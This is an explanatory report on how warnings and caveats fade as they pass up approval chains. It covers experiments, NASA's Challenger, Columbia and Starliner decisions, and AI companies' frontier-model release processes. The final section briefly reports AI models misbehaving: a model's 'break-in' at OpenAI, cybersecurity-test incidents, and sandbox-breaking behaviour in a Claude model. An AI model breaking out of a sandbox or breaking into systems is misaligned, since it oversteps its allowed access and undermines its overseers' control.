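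It is also unclear how much of the reduction was a loss, because part of a manager's job is to stop poor ideas. The researchers used features such as word counts as a rough measure of quality and would have preferred to have several people reassess the ideas. They caution that passing more information upward is not always better.

Sixty students took part in a laboratory experiment on why managers might hold ideas back. In each round, a student received ten ideas, five of which were worth pursuing, and could afford to check six of the ten precisely. The student then chose which ideas to send to a chain of one or two computer-simulated superiors. Everyone earned more when the organisation made fewer mistakes.

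With no other costs, students sent up slightly more ideas when they had two superiors instead of one, but the difference could have been due to chance. In a second condition, they lost money for each bad idea they sent up, to represent fear of criticism, and they sent up slightly fewer ideas when there was a second superior. In a third, they paid a fee for every idea they sent up, to represent the time spent answering questions about it, and they sent up about two fewer ideas per round when there was a second superior.

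The researchers concluded that the burden of sending something up matters much more than fear of criticism. I would not rely on that comparison, because they chose the sizes of the fee and the penalty. The fee was 200 units for every idea sent up, and the penalty was 400 units for each bad one. A student who sent up the five good ideas would pay 1,000 units in fees and nothing in penalties. Still, the experiment shows that people can hold back information without being afraid or dishonest. If raising an exception means a form, a meeting and a week of questions, some people will decide that a small doubt is not worth raising.

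### Competing for a budget

Managers may also exaggerate to win resources. *Project selection with biased advice* (Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman, 2025) tested this in a laboratory game. Each adviser privately learned whether their project was good or poor and described it to a decision-maker, who could accept one project or wait for new ones. Advisers earned money only if the decision-maker chose their project, and they faced no penalty for lying.

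An adviser with a poor project had some reason to admit it, because a better one might come along in a later round. But another adviser's project might win first, and this was more likely when there were more advisers. As the theory predicted, participants lied more when they had more competitors and told the truth more when poor projects paid less. In several versions of the game, they were also more truthful than the theory predicted. This is some evidence against Tullock's and Downs's pessimism, although participants became less honest when they played the game repeatedly.

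The result suggests that an organisation can improve reports by changing what happens after a team gives bad news. A team is more likely to admit that its brakes are unready if it expects to keep its budget and try again in March than if it expects to be replaced permanently.

### What officials know before they report

Information can be lost between levels only if the lower levels had it. In *Hierarchy and Information*, Rogger and Somani (2018) asked 1,831 Ethiopian officials in 382 organisations about the places they served, including quantities such as a district's population or the number of children in primary school, and compared the answers with census, survey and administrative data.

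Forty-nine per cent of the officials made errors of at least 50 per cent. For questions about the officials' own responsibilities, such as asking education officials about education, the figure was 62 per cent. In a simple model where officials divided money among districts according to their own population estimates, a district whose population they overestimated (at the 75th percentile of errors) would receive 30 per cent more than it should.

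Local officials were better informed than central ones only where management was good enough. In the organisations with the weakest monitoring, district staff knew no more about their own districts than their colleagues in the capital did, so better reporting up the chain would not have helped. The same applies to the foreign mentors in Kabul who rated Afghan police districts by telephone.

The researchers then sent randomly selected officials a briefing that looked like an ordinary government circular and gave all the correct figures. These officials' later errors were 0.28 of a standard deviation smaller than the others'. The whole improvement came from organisations with below-average management. In the better-managed ones, officials presumably already had ways to find out what they needed.

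Rogger and Somani measured what officials knew, not what they passed on, so their results cannot show how much information was lost at each level. The benchmark data may also contain errors, although hardly enough to explain officials' mistakes of 50 per cent. The experiment does suggest that senior officials could benefit from receiving the underlying facts directly.

### Do warnings fade along a chain?

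In most of the cases so far, warnings got weaker as they traveled. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd et al., 2015) provides the main experimental evidence against treating this as a general rule. It studied 15 chains in which people talked, one after another, about the risks of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical used in some soaps. The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations and followed each one down its chain.

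The chains soon diverged, with the average difference between them rising from 0.53 at the first position to 0.87 at the tenth, on a scale from 0 (the same information) to 1 (nothing in common). The message about risk could also become more alarming as it was passed along. Campbell's finding that reports drift towards the reporter's own attitudes would explain this if many of the participants already distrusted the chemical. The same drift would make a warning fade in an organisation whose members believe that their aircraft is "safe anyway". Whether a warning is strengthened or weakened would then depend on what the people in the chain already think, so a cautious organisation could exaggerate a risk.

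*Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), another experimental study of repeated retelling, notes that people distort information they pass on by word of mouth even when they mean well.

With experience, groups can also come to spread true warnings further than false reassurance. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, participants sent "safe" or "danger" signals to their neighbours in a network when a simulated disaster might strike. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, whether or not they were true. A follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, let groups play several rounds. False safe signals reached more people than true warnings in the first round with a disaster, but fewer in later rounds. Participants could signal several neighbours at once, so the networks resemble colleagues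 talking in an office more than a chain of endorsements.

In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour, followed its spread and found "absolutely no indication of distortion". People passed it on much more when the issue was important to them. The researchers had expected distortion because of laboratory studies, in which each person hears a story once and retells it once. In ordinary life, people can ask for a repeat or hear the same thing from someone else, and a rumour is usually short. A readiness assessment with three caveats is harder to pass on intact, but its readers could also ask questions if they had a reason to.

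### Chains of language models

Organisations can now use a language model to write the summary at each level. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tracked separate pieces of information as such models repeatedly rewrote one another's text. Two-thirds of the pieces disappeared within the first 20 rounds, after which about nine, or 34 per cent, remained fairly stable.

A chain that lost the same share at every step would not level off like this. If it kept 34 per cent after 20 rounds, it would be losing about 5 per cent each round and would have only 12 per cent left after 40. The stable remainder suggests that some pieces of information are sturdy and others fragile, like the caveats in the earlier calculation. For a safety report, it matters most which pieces are fragile, and the overall percentage doesn't show that. Most approval chains also have far fewer than 20 steps, so they should lose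 less in total.

In the last step, a model rewrote the text for a human reader, which neither restored the missing information nor lost any more. The data-processing inequality implies that a model working only from the previous version could not have recovered it. An approver who receives a fluent final summary may be unable to tell how much information earlier rewrites removed.

*Lost Before Translation* also raises the possibility that models have a default level of certainty. Hedges are hard to compress, so if each rewrite has even a small chance of altering one, repeated rewriting could make a cautious text and a confident text on the same subject sound equally certain. Graeber and colleagues found a similar effect in people after one retelling. In an approval chain, the approver would then see the model's default level of certainty instead of the test team's.

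Organisations can check for this more easily than they can check a conversation, because they can keep every version and have someone compare the caveats before the decision. They can also tell the model to preserve each caveat, although a reminder that works on people may not work on a model.

### Why accident inquiries cannot give a rate

Inquiries provide the most detailed evidence on approval chains, but they start with failures. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 approvals, ten end in accidents, and investigators find that a manager dropped an important caveat in eight of those ten. The ten accident files don't show how often managers dropped important caveats in the other 990 approvals. If it happened in 800 of the 1,000 approvals overall, the loss was just as common when nothing went wrong, and there is no sign that it contributed to the accidents. If it happened in only 50, approvals with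 a missing caveat were about 76 times as likely to end in an accident as the rest.

The night before Challenger's launch, managers discussing its seals made this kind of mistake when they compared temperatures only for flights with seal damage. To learn how often approval chains lose caveats, and how much it matters, researchers would need to examine successful approvals just as closely as failures. But no one gathers 600,000 pages of records on an aircraft that flies safely. Cases in which a caveat reached the top and stopped a launch are also easy to miss, because no accident follows to draw attention to them.

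Audits avoid part of this problem. In 2010, more than a decade before the collapse, SIGAR compared the ratings of 18 Afghan units with their actual condition. But auditors often look where they suspect trouble, so their findings may not be typical either.

Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues point out that an expert who knows more than the decision-maker usually knows more than the researcher too, which makes it hard to compare the expert's report with the truth. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by setting the true answer themselves, but their experiments lack real superiors and real consequences.

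| Study | Setting | Transfers measured | What people or models passed on | Real superiors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graeber and colleagues | Online experiment | 1 | Forecasts and their reliability | No |
| Manis and colleagues | Laboratory | 1 | A talk about marijuana laws | No |
| Moussaïd and colleagues | Experiment | Chains of 10 | Information about a chemical's risks | No |
| Reitzig and Maciejovsky (field study) | Company | 1 | Employees' ideas | Yes |
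| Rogger and Somani | Government | None | Nothing; the study measured knowledge | Yes |
| *Lost Before Translation* | Language models | 20 or more | Information in a text | No |

The company study has the setting most like multi-level approval, because real managers decided what to send to real superiors. The forecast experiments are closest in content, because they measured the loss of a claim separately from the loss of information about its reliability. None of these studies followed a written safety assessment with known caveats through several levels of people who had to sign it and would be accountable for the result. They also didn't measure whether an approver who received the missing caveat would have decided differently.

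Schachter and Burdick's method could be adapted to measure both the loss at each level and its effect on decisions. During a training exercise, an organisation could send an assessment with known caveats through the usual endorsements and compare the versions at each level. It could then give half of the final approvers the original and see how many changed their decision.

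## Did NASA's reforms keep warnings intact after Challenger?

NASA changed its approval chain after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and again after losing Columbia in 2003. Each time, investigators later examined how the changed chain had handled a danger to a crew. This history resembles a long trial of remedies, though without a control group.

### What NASA changed after 1986

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the first round of reforms. NASA redesigned the booster joint, which grounded the shuttle for 32 months. It moved management of the shuttle program from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington, to prevent the communication failures that had contributed to the accident. It also set up a safety office at headquarters, which had to sign the certificate of flight readiness.

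The Rogers Commission wanted NASA's headquarters safety office to have direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA instead left each centre's safety staff under the centre's own director. By 2003 the shuttle program office had returned to Johnson Space Center, and the program's budget had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade. Programs paid the centres for safety work, so the people who checked the shuttle depended on the shuttle program for their funding. One manager at Johnson both advised the program on safety and ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, which in the view of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board required him to assess his own activities independently.

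NASA kept a thorough record of known dangers. Its list of critical items contained 5,396 hazards, of which 4,222 were in the most serious categories, and 3,233 of those had waivers. More than a third of the waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. In 1983 headquarters had learned from a single waiver that the booster joint had no reliable backup. Twenty years later, a manager with more than 3,000 waivers to consider could not easily tell which ones deserved attention.

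### How foam became an accepted risk

Insulating foam had been falling off the shuttle's external fuel tank since the early flights. In October 2002, a large piece came off the ramp around a strut connecting the shuttle to the tank and hit a booster. NASA had treated every earlier foam loss from this ramp as an "In-Flight Anomaly". This time the program's managers classed it as an "action", with a deadline after the next launch.

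At the readiness review for that launch, the tank's project team presented charts stating that foam loss had never been a "safety of flight" issue. Reviewers objected to the wording. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, asked for a hazard assessment, and officials insisted on the label "accepted risk". NASA defined an accepted risk as a known threat that engineers cannot completely eliminate, whereas "no safety-of-flight issue" meant that the crew and vehicle were not in danger. The reviewers had restored a caveat, but the launch went ahead and managers soon returned to the more comforting label. Linda Ham, who attended the review but did not question the team's rationale there, later wrote to her boss that the "rationale was lousy then and still is".

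### What the engineers knew about Columbia

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, foam from the same ramp hit its left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, heat entered through the damage and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven people aboard.

The day after Columbia's launch, photo analysts noticed that foam had struck the shuttle. Over the weekend, Boeing engineers estimated that the foam measured up to 20 by 16 by 6 inches and had hit at about 500 miles an hour. They used a formula called Crater to predict how deeply it had penetrated the heat-resistant tiles under the wing. Engineers had tested Crater only on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and this one could be 640 times as large. The Board later put the figure at 400. The formula predicts that depth grows roughly with the square root of the product of the debris's length and diameter. At the same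 speed, it would predict that the cylinder representing Columbia's foam went about 11 times as deep as the largest test cylinder, but nobody had checked whether the formula still held at that size.

The Crater formula predicted damage deeper than the tile's thickness. The engineers discounted this because the formula had overestimated damage in tests and did not allow for a stronger layer at the base of each tile. Those tests, however, had used only small debris.

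The front edge of the wing was made of carbon panels, for which the engineers had a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted penetration at angles steeper than 15 degrees, and in one of their scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. They judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. Some of the engineers were uneasy about this, but nobody analyzed the panels further, and the fatal damage turned out to be there.

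Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team that did this work. In *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, Rocha (2011) shows a short calculation that the team should have made but did not. It puts the force of the impact at thousands of pounds, more than a carbon panel could withstand. Better reporting could not have conveyed this result because nobody had calculated it, and the same was true of the temperature comparison missing before Challenger's launch.

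The team knew it needed a photograph of the wing, which the military could have tried to take. Rocha sent the request through his own engineering department, so program managers saw it as a technical wish rather than an operational need. Two other requests had already reached managers by different routes. Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, asked several managers whether anybody had a "requirement" for images, and none of them claimed one. She had the military stop its preparations within 90 minutes of starting them, without asking the engineers who were analysing the strike.

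The engineers then heard that they would have to show a "mandatory" need for the images, which was hard to do without having them. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The team also considered adding a slide about the images to its presentation, but dropped the idea.

### From the slides to the minutes

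The team presented its results at 7 a.m. on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the flight. An hour later he summarised them for the Mission Management Team. The table traces the assessment using the Board's account and transcripts.

| Stage | Conclusion | Doubts that were still attached |
|---|---|---|
| Team's analysis, 18–23 January | Damage probably less than Crater predicted | Formula far outside its tests; point of impact unknown; carbon panels judged from ice tests; photograph needed |
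| Briefing to McCormack, 7 a.m. | No safety-of-flight issue found | Formula far outside its tests; point of impact unknown; one case unfinished |
| McCormack to the Mission Management Team, 8 a.m. | Possibly "significant tile damage", but no burn-through | "A lot of uncertainty" about size, place and angle; one case unfinished |
| Ham, repeating the point for people on the telephone | "No safety of flight kind of issue" | None |
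| Official minutes | No mention of the strike | None |

The conclusion barely changed between the first briefing and Ham's summary, and the engineers agreed with it. Rocha endorsed it on 26 January, after talking to Boeing's analysts. He warned McCormack that Ham might wrongly think the analysis had been complete two days earlier, and McCormack corrected this at the next meeting. By then the remaining case had led to the same conclusion, so the correction made no difference. The limits of the Crater formula would have mattered more, but McCormack had described it to Ham's team as the "official evaluation tool" without mentioning them.

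Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of evidence, analysed a slide from the 7 a.m. briefing. Its title stated that test data indicated "conservatism" for tile penetration. The word sounds reassuring about the tiles, but it referred to the models. The slide mentioned the difference in size between the foam and the test pieces only at the bottom. "Significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect to damage that would kill the crew. Tufte suggested that an accurate title would have called the models irrelevant.

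The Board included Tufte's analysis in its report. It concluded that explanations and supporting information are filtered out as reports move up a hierarchy, and that a senior manager could easily read this slide without realising that lives were at risk. It also criticised NASA for using slides instead of technical papers.

The slide probably did less harm than its fame suggests. Ham's team did not see it at the 8 a.m. meeting, because McCormack spoke without the charts. At the earlier briefing, the engineers had stressed the uncertainties aloud to a room so full that people stood in the hallway. Several engineers felt that managers had listened only for the conclusion. A written paper would have let a sceptical reader check what Crater could do, but managers at both levels would first have had to ask for one.

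### What managers could have learned by asking

Two days before that meeting, Ham had asked Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration, whether foam was too light to cause dangerous damage. Austin answered "NO" and explained that foam could fatally damage the shuttle. He listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas. The briefing on 24 January did not include this caveat.

At the briefing, Ham mostly asked McCormack to confirm that there was no problem. When she asked "What do you mean by that?", he told her that the shuttle might have lost an entire tile. She then asked whether this would be "a turnaround issue only", meaning a repair between flights, and he said "Right". Crater had never been tested on debris this large, and the engineers still wanted a photograph, but no one asked about either.

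Ham had already said that there was not much anyone could do about damage in orbit, which made such questions seem pointless. NASA later studied whether she was right. If managers had confirmed the damage within the first week, staff working around the clock could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready by 10 February. Columbia's crew could have survived until 15 February, when they would have run out of canisters for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The rescue plan assumed no serious technical problems, but NASA thought it feasible.

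Austin's reply also shows that lost information was only part of the problem. The Board found that senior managers had correctly identified how dangerous a foam strike could be but did little to follow up. They trusted a tile expert, Calvin Schomburg, who repeatedly told them that the damage was a maintenance matter. Schomburg was not an expert on the carbon panels, and the managers did not clearly distinguish between the panels and the tiles.

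### The changes after Columbia

The second round of reforms dealt more directly with disagreement. The main reform was independent technical authority, which separated engineering and safety specialists from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Safety representatives had attended the meetings about Columbia's wing but raised no challenges. NASA also established a separate engineering and safety centre that could examine problems on its own initiative.

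Rocha lists the practical changes made after Columbia. Johnson Space Center's director of engineering joined the Mission Management Team, which began to meet every day. The rules had already required daily meetings, but the team met only five times during Columbia's 16-day flight. Engineers could now e-mail senior managers directly, fill in anonymous forms at meetings or raise a formal dissent.

NASA already held polls at readiness reviews before the Columbia accident, but the later rules for commercial spacecraft also let members record a disagreement.

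O'Connor's behaviour is the best evidence of change. In January 2003 a colleague told him about a possible request for photographs of Columbia, and he deferred to the shuttle's managers. In 2006 he voted against launching Discovery because of foam. The new rules may have made him bolder, but the memory of Columbia could have been enough.

Rocha describes another success, when NASA prepared a rescue flight in case a shuttle was damaged on its way to the Hubble telescope. Engineers took their concerns about the rescue up the management chain as a group, and this "worked beautifully". But he warned that managers listen to everything just after an accident, then listen less as time passes. By 2011 he thought they were inviting dissent less often.

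### Starliner's thrusters

Boeing's Starliner capsule tested the reforms under a different arrangement, in which Boeing owned the spacecraft and NASA bought the flight. The capsule launched on 5 June 2024 with the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, who expected to spend one or two weeks in space. As it approached the space station, five thrusters failed and the capsule temporarily lost the ability to move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked.

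NASA released its investigators' report in February 2026. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the investigators found that tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that heat around the thrusters "could exceed qualification limits", the limits within which engineers had proved that the hardware worked. Thrusters failed on that flight and on the second uncrewed flight in 2022. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, complained that the inquiries into those flights had often stopped before finding the root cause and had accepted some failures as unexplained.

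NASA nevertheless accepted the risk of thruster trouble on the crewed flight. The investigators concluded that it did so without resolving the heat problem, "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks". The people who accepted the risk knew that thrusters had failed before, but not how serious the failures were. This resembles the history of the shuttle's seals, which Vaughan called normalization of deviance, more than it resembles the loss of a caveat between two levels of approval.

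NASA also lacked some of the information its staff would have needed to raise a dissent. The investigators named NASA's "hands-off approach" to the contract as one of three root causes, because it left the agency with too little data about the spacecraft. The others were Boeing's weak systems engineering and a culture that accepted more risk so that two companies could fly crews. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* adds that NASA did not use its contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator data, and so did not fully analyse failures in the simulations.

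The schedule made careful review harder. For 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the program was within six months of a planned launch date. WLRN (2026) quotes Isaacman as saying that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

### How NASA treated dissent about the return

While Starliner was docked, NASA and Boeing argued for weeks about whether it could bring the astronauts home. The investigators interviewed 66 people, and The Space Review quotes several who described the meetings. One recalled yelling, and another called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Arguing against the optimists felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some thought Boeing should have had to show that the capsule was safe, but instead NASA had to show that it was unsafe. The engineers who wanted photographs of Columbia had also been expected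 to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. The capsule landed in September, but a different thruster, in the crew module, failed during the return. If the one remaining thruster for that direction of control had also failed, anyone aboard would have died. The astronauts came home in March 2025 on a SpaceX spacecraft.

There is only indirect evidence that dissent led NASA to return Starliner empty. NASA attributes the decision to flight data and ground tests of the thrusters. The investigators criticised how managers treated dissent but did not conclude that it had decided the outcome. According to The Space Review, an empty return became more likely as weeks passed without a solution to the thruster problems. Objections probably helped to keep the question open for that long. NASA also had a second spacecraft, so it could act on a doubt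 without first proving that Starliner was dangerous. Ham had believed she had no such option, and before the launch NASA could avoid the risk only by delaying again.

The investigation led to 61 recommendations, according to Bloomberg (2026). One was to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, so that it would enter the agency's mishap database and later teams could learn from it. NASA had classed the problems on the 2019 flight as a "high visibility close call", but gave the crewed flight no such label at the time. Charlie Precourt, a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, thought that a prompt classification would have made it much clearer who had to decide about the return. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that the classification took 21 months, partly because the reporting rules were ambiguous.

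Isaacman accepted the classification and promised that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers understood and corrected the causes, fully qualified the propulsion system and carried out the appropriate recommendations. He put the cost of the flight's problems at about $200 million, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

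### Which reforms worked, and what did they cost?

The headquarters safety office was meant to give warnings a way around the program, and it did hear about the concern over Columbia. On 29 January 2003 one of its managers discussed an offer of military photographs with William Readdy, the associate administrator for space flight. Readdy accepted, but only if taking them did not interfere with other work, because the Mission Management Team had found no safety-of-flight issue. The offer produced no photographs. The safety office had reached a very senior official, but he relied on the team's conclusion without knowing how uncertain it was.

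Dissent procedures are meant to preserve disagreement, and in 2006 they did so with almost no delay, since the objectors chose not to appeal. They did much less for people arguing about Starliner in daily meetings. Those meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case the big decision came up, while technical teams complained that they lacked time to study the data. A formal appeal might have been quicker. Technical authority is harder to judge, because it makes specialists independent of a program's managers but cannot give them data that the contractor holds.

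Routine inspection looks like the most reliable of the reforms. After Columbia, the Board recommended making photographs of every shuttle in orbit a standard requirement, and NASA began to supply engineers with detailed images. Engineers no longer had to persuade a manager that a photograph was "mandatory". Inspection preserves the evidence itself, so it depends less on who is willing to speak up. It must have produced extra alarms, because engineers had to assess marks like those that had gone unnoticed on earlier safe flights. NASA also had to prepare repair kits and rescue flights, without which the images would have been of little use.

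Safe flights since Columbia are weak evidence on their own that the reforms worked. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, and SpaceX's capsule has completed 12 crewed missions for NASA. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and if the risk had stayed the same, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights in a row. Defenders of the reforms can fairly point out that successes leave few records. A better measure would be how often a doubt changed NASA's plans, as it did with Starliner's empty return, and how often the doubt proved groundless.

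## How does a safety judgement reach the people who approve an AI model?

AI companies also assess readiness before a release, because a powerful model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each publish a framework for these assessments.

The main judgement in all three frameworks is whether a model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of ability dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for each kind of risk, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a model that reaches "High". If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

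### Three approval chains

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and first assessment | Company staff | Mostly company staff, with some outside testers | Company staff |
| Review | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues, and usually outside experts | A corporate governance body |
| Decision | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
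| Board | A committee oversees decisions and can delay a release | Hears after the decision, but must approve in one special case | Little published |

At OpenAI, staff compile their results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

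These arrangements may be changing. Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Google has published less detail. Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. For models with critical capabilities, staff also write a safety case, the kind of document that BAE left unfinished for the Nimrod. Google DeepMind (2025) allows general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" approves this case. The company updated its framework in April 2026. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section "thin" and criticises the continued reliance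 on internal judgement.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, company experts assess the risks of Anthropic's models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues then check the report for weak methods and missing evidence. Their feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release plans can go ahead.

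The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help to oversee the company, receive the decision, the report and the feedback only after this approval. The policy requires directors and trustees to approve the report only if Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

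A Risk Report covers the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication and does not certify a particular model for launch. Anthropic may release several more models before the next report. It publishes a system card for each new model, containing the test results and its safety judgements. If the new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must also explain how the risks have changed.

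Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to set out the evidence, describe the risk that remains after safeguards, and state when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Colleagues' criticism must also go to the approvers. This rule is particularly useful because it prevents the people who write the report from deciding alone which doubts the chief executive hears about. But the policy does not require the report to give a level of confidence for each threshold judgement.

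### "Not reached", with some uncertainty

In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026), the biological weapons judgement presents a grade and its caveat together. Anthropic released the same model to the general public, with stricter safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1. The card applies two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

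Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. The card is more than 200 pages long, but the caveat appears on its first page of text, directly after the grade. A TSB director, by contrast, would have had to search a data room to find SABIS's unfinished tests.

In an independent assessment of the card's public evidence, MCNAIR found that the judgement rested mostly on exercises in which people tried to use the models for such work. The models had failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. A reader of the summary would learn that Anthropic had "some uncertainty", but not that its conclusion depended so heavily on these exercises.

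The grade also does not show how close a model is to the threshold. Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Graders estimated that participants who used Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no participant's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports Anthropic's conclusion. These figures come from *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the commentator Mowshowitz, who agreed with the grade but wanted to know what result would have changed it.

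Anthropic argues in its policy that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it does not set the deciding result in advance. This avoids tying a serious decision to a test that may soon be obsolete, but outsiders cannot check its judgement of a model as they could check a US Army unit's personnel level, which is determined by a percentage.

Anthropic did express doubt in other judgements in the September card. It rated the risk that the model's own behaviour would lead to catastrophe as "low", up from "very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. It also classed the result of a test of online influence campaigns as "inconclusive". A version of the model without safeguards had scored high enough to suggest that it might have reached a higher threshold, but the test used simulated people as targets,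 and scores seemed to have reached the top of the test's useful range.

OpenAI acted on a provisional grade without waiting for confirmation. In August 2026 the company announced that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI had paused a significant amount of research related to Astra and cybersecurity until the work could meet a tougher security standard. A break-in by another of its models had also given the company reason for caution. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold.

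### What an outside reviewer could see

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. One way to reach it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as before, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the change and further acceleration likely. At that speed, two years of ordinary progress would take one year. If a normal year of better methods and more computing is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, a year at double speed would be equivalent to multiplying it by about 81 (9 × 9).

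In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

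The public statement was consistent with the company's best estimate, but it left out a caveat about how easily the answer could have been different. Readers learned of the caveat only because an outsider had seen both texts.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, about 16 weeks after that date, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime.

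Two more Anthropic documents followed within a week. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". According to Mowshowitz, the card's estimate of the acceleration was 1.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic recalculated the estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. On 10 November, the company told potential investors that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

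Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the card concerned one model and the filing concerned the company's future research. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 itself as having reached the threshold. The 32 results are a good reason not to read "not met" as "well below", but they do not amount to a 32 per cent chance that the model had reached the threshold, which also depends on why progress sped up. The filing also gave readers a fuller answer than the card, because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress.

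Outside review did not let the public check all of this. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could list the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss, so readers at least know what kind of support is missing. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other companies speed up too.

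The policy requires outside review in two situations: when the trust asks for it, and when a Risk Report covers a model that has reached the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version of the policy, describes this threshold as "a very high bar". The company decides whether a model has reached it, and that judgement can also determine whether an outsider must see the evidence.

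When a full review is required, the trust must approve the choice of reviewer, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer receives a report with almost no redactions within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has already made the decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the review before the board and the trust see the report, but has not committed to this.

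Other outsiders test models before release. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design tested Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Outside testers can find problems that the company has missed, and Anthropic considers their results when it decides on a launch. But they may not test the same version that the public receives. Mowshowitz notes that METR had an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one.

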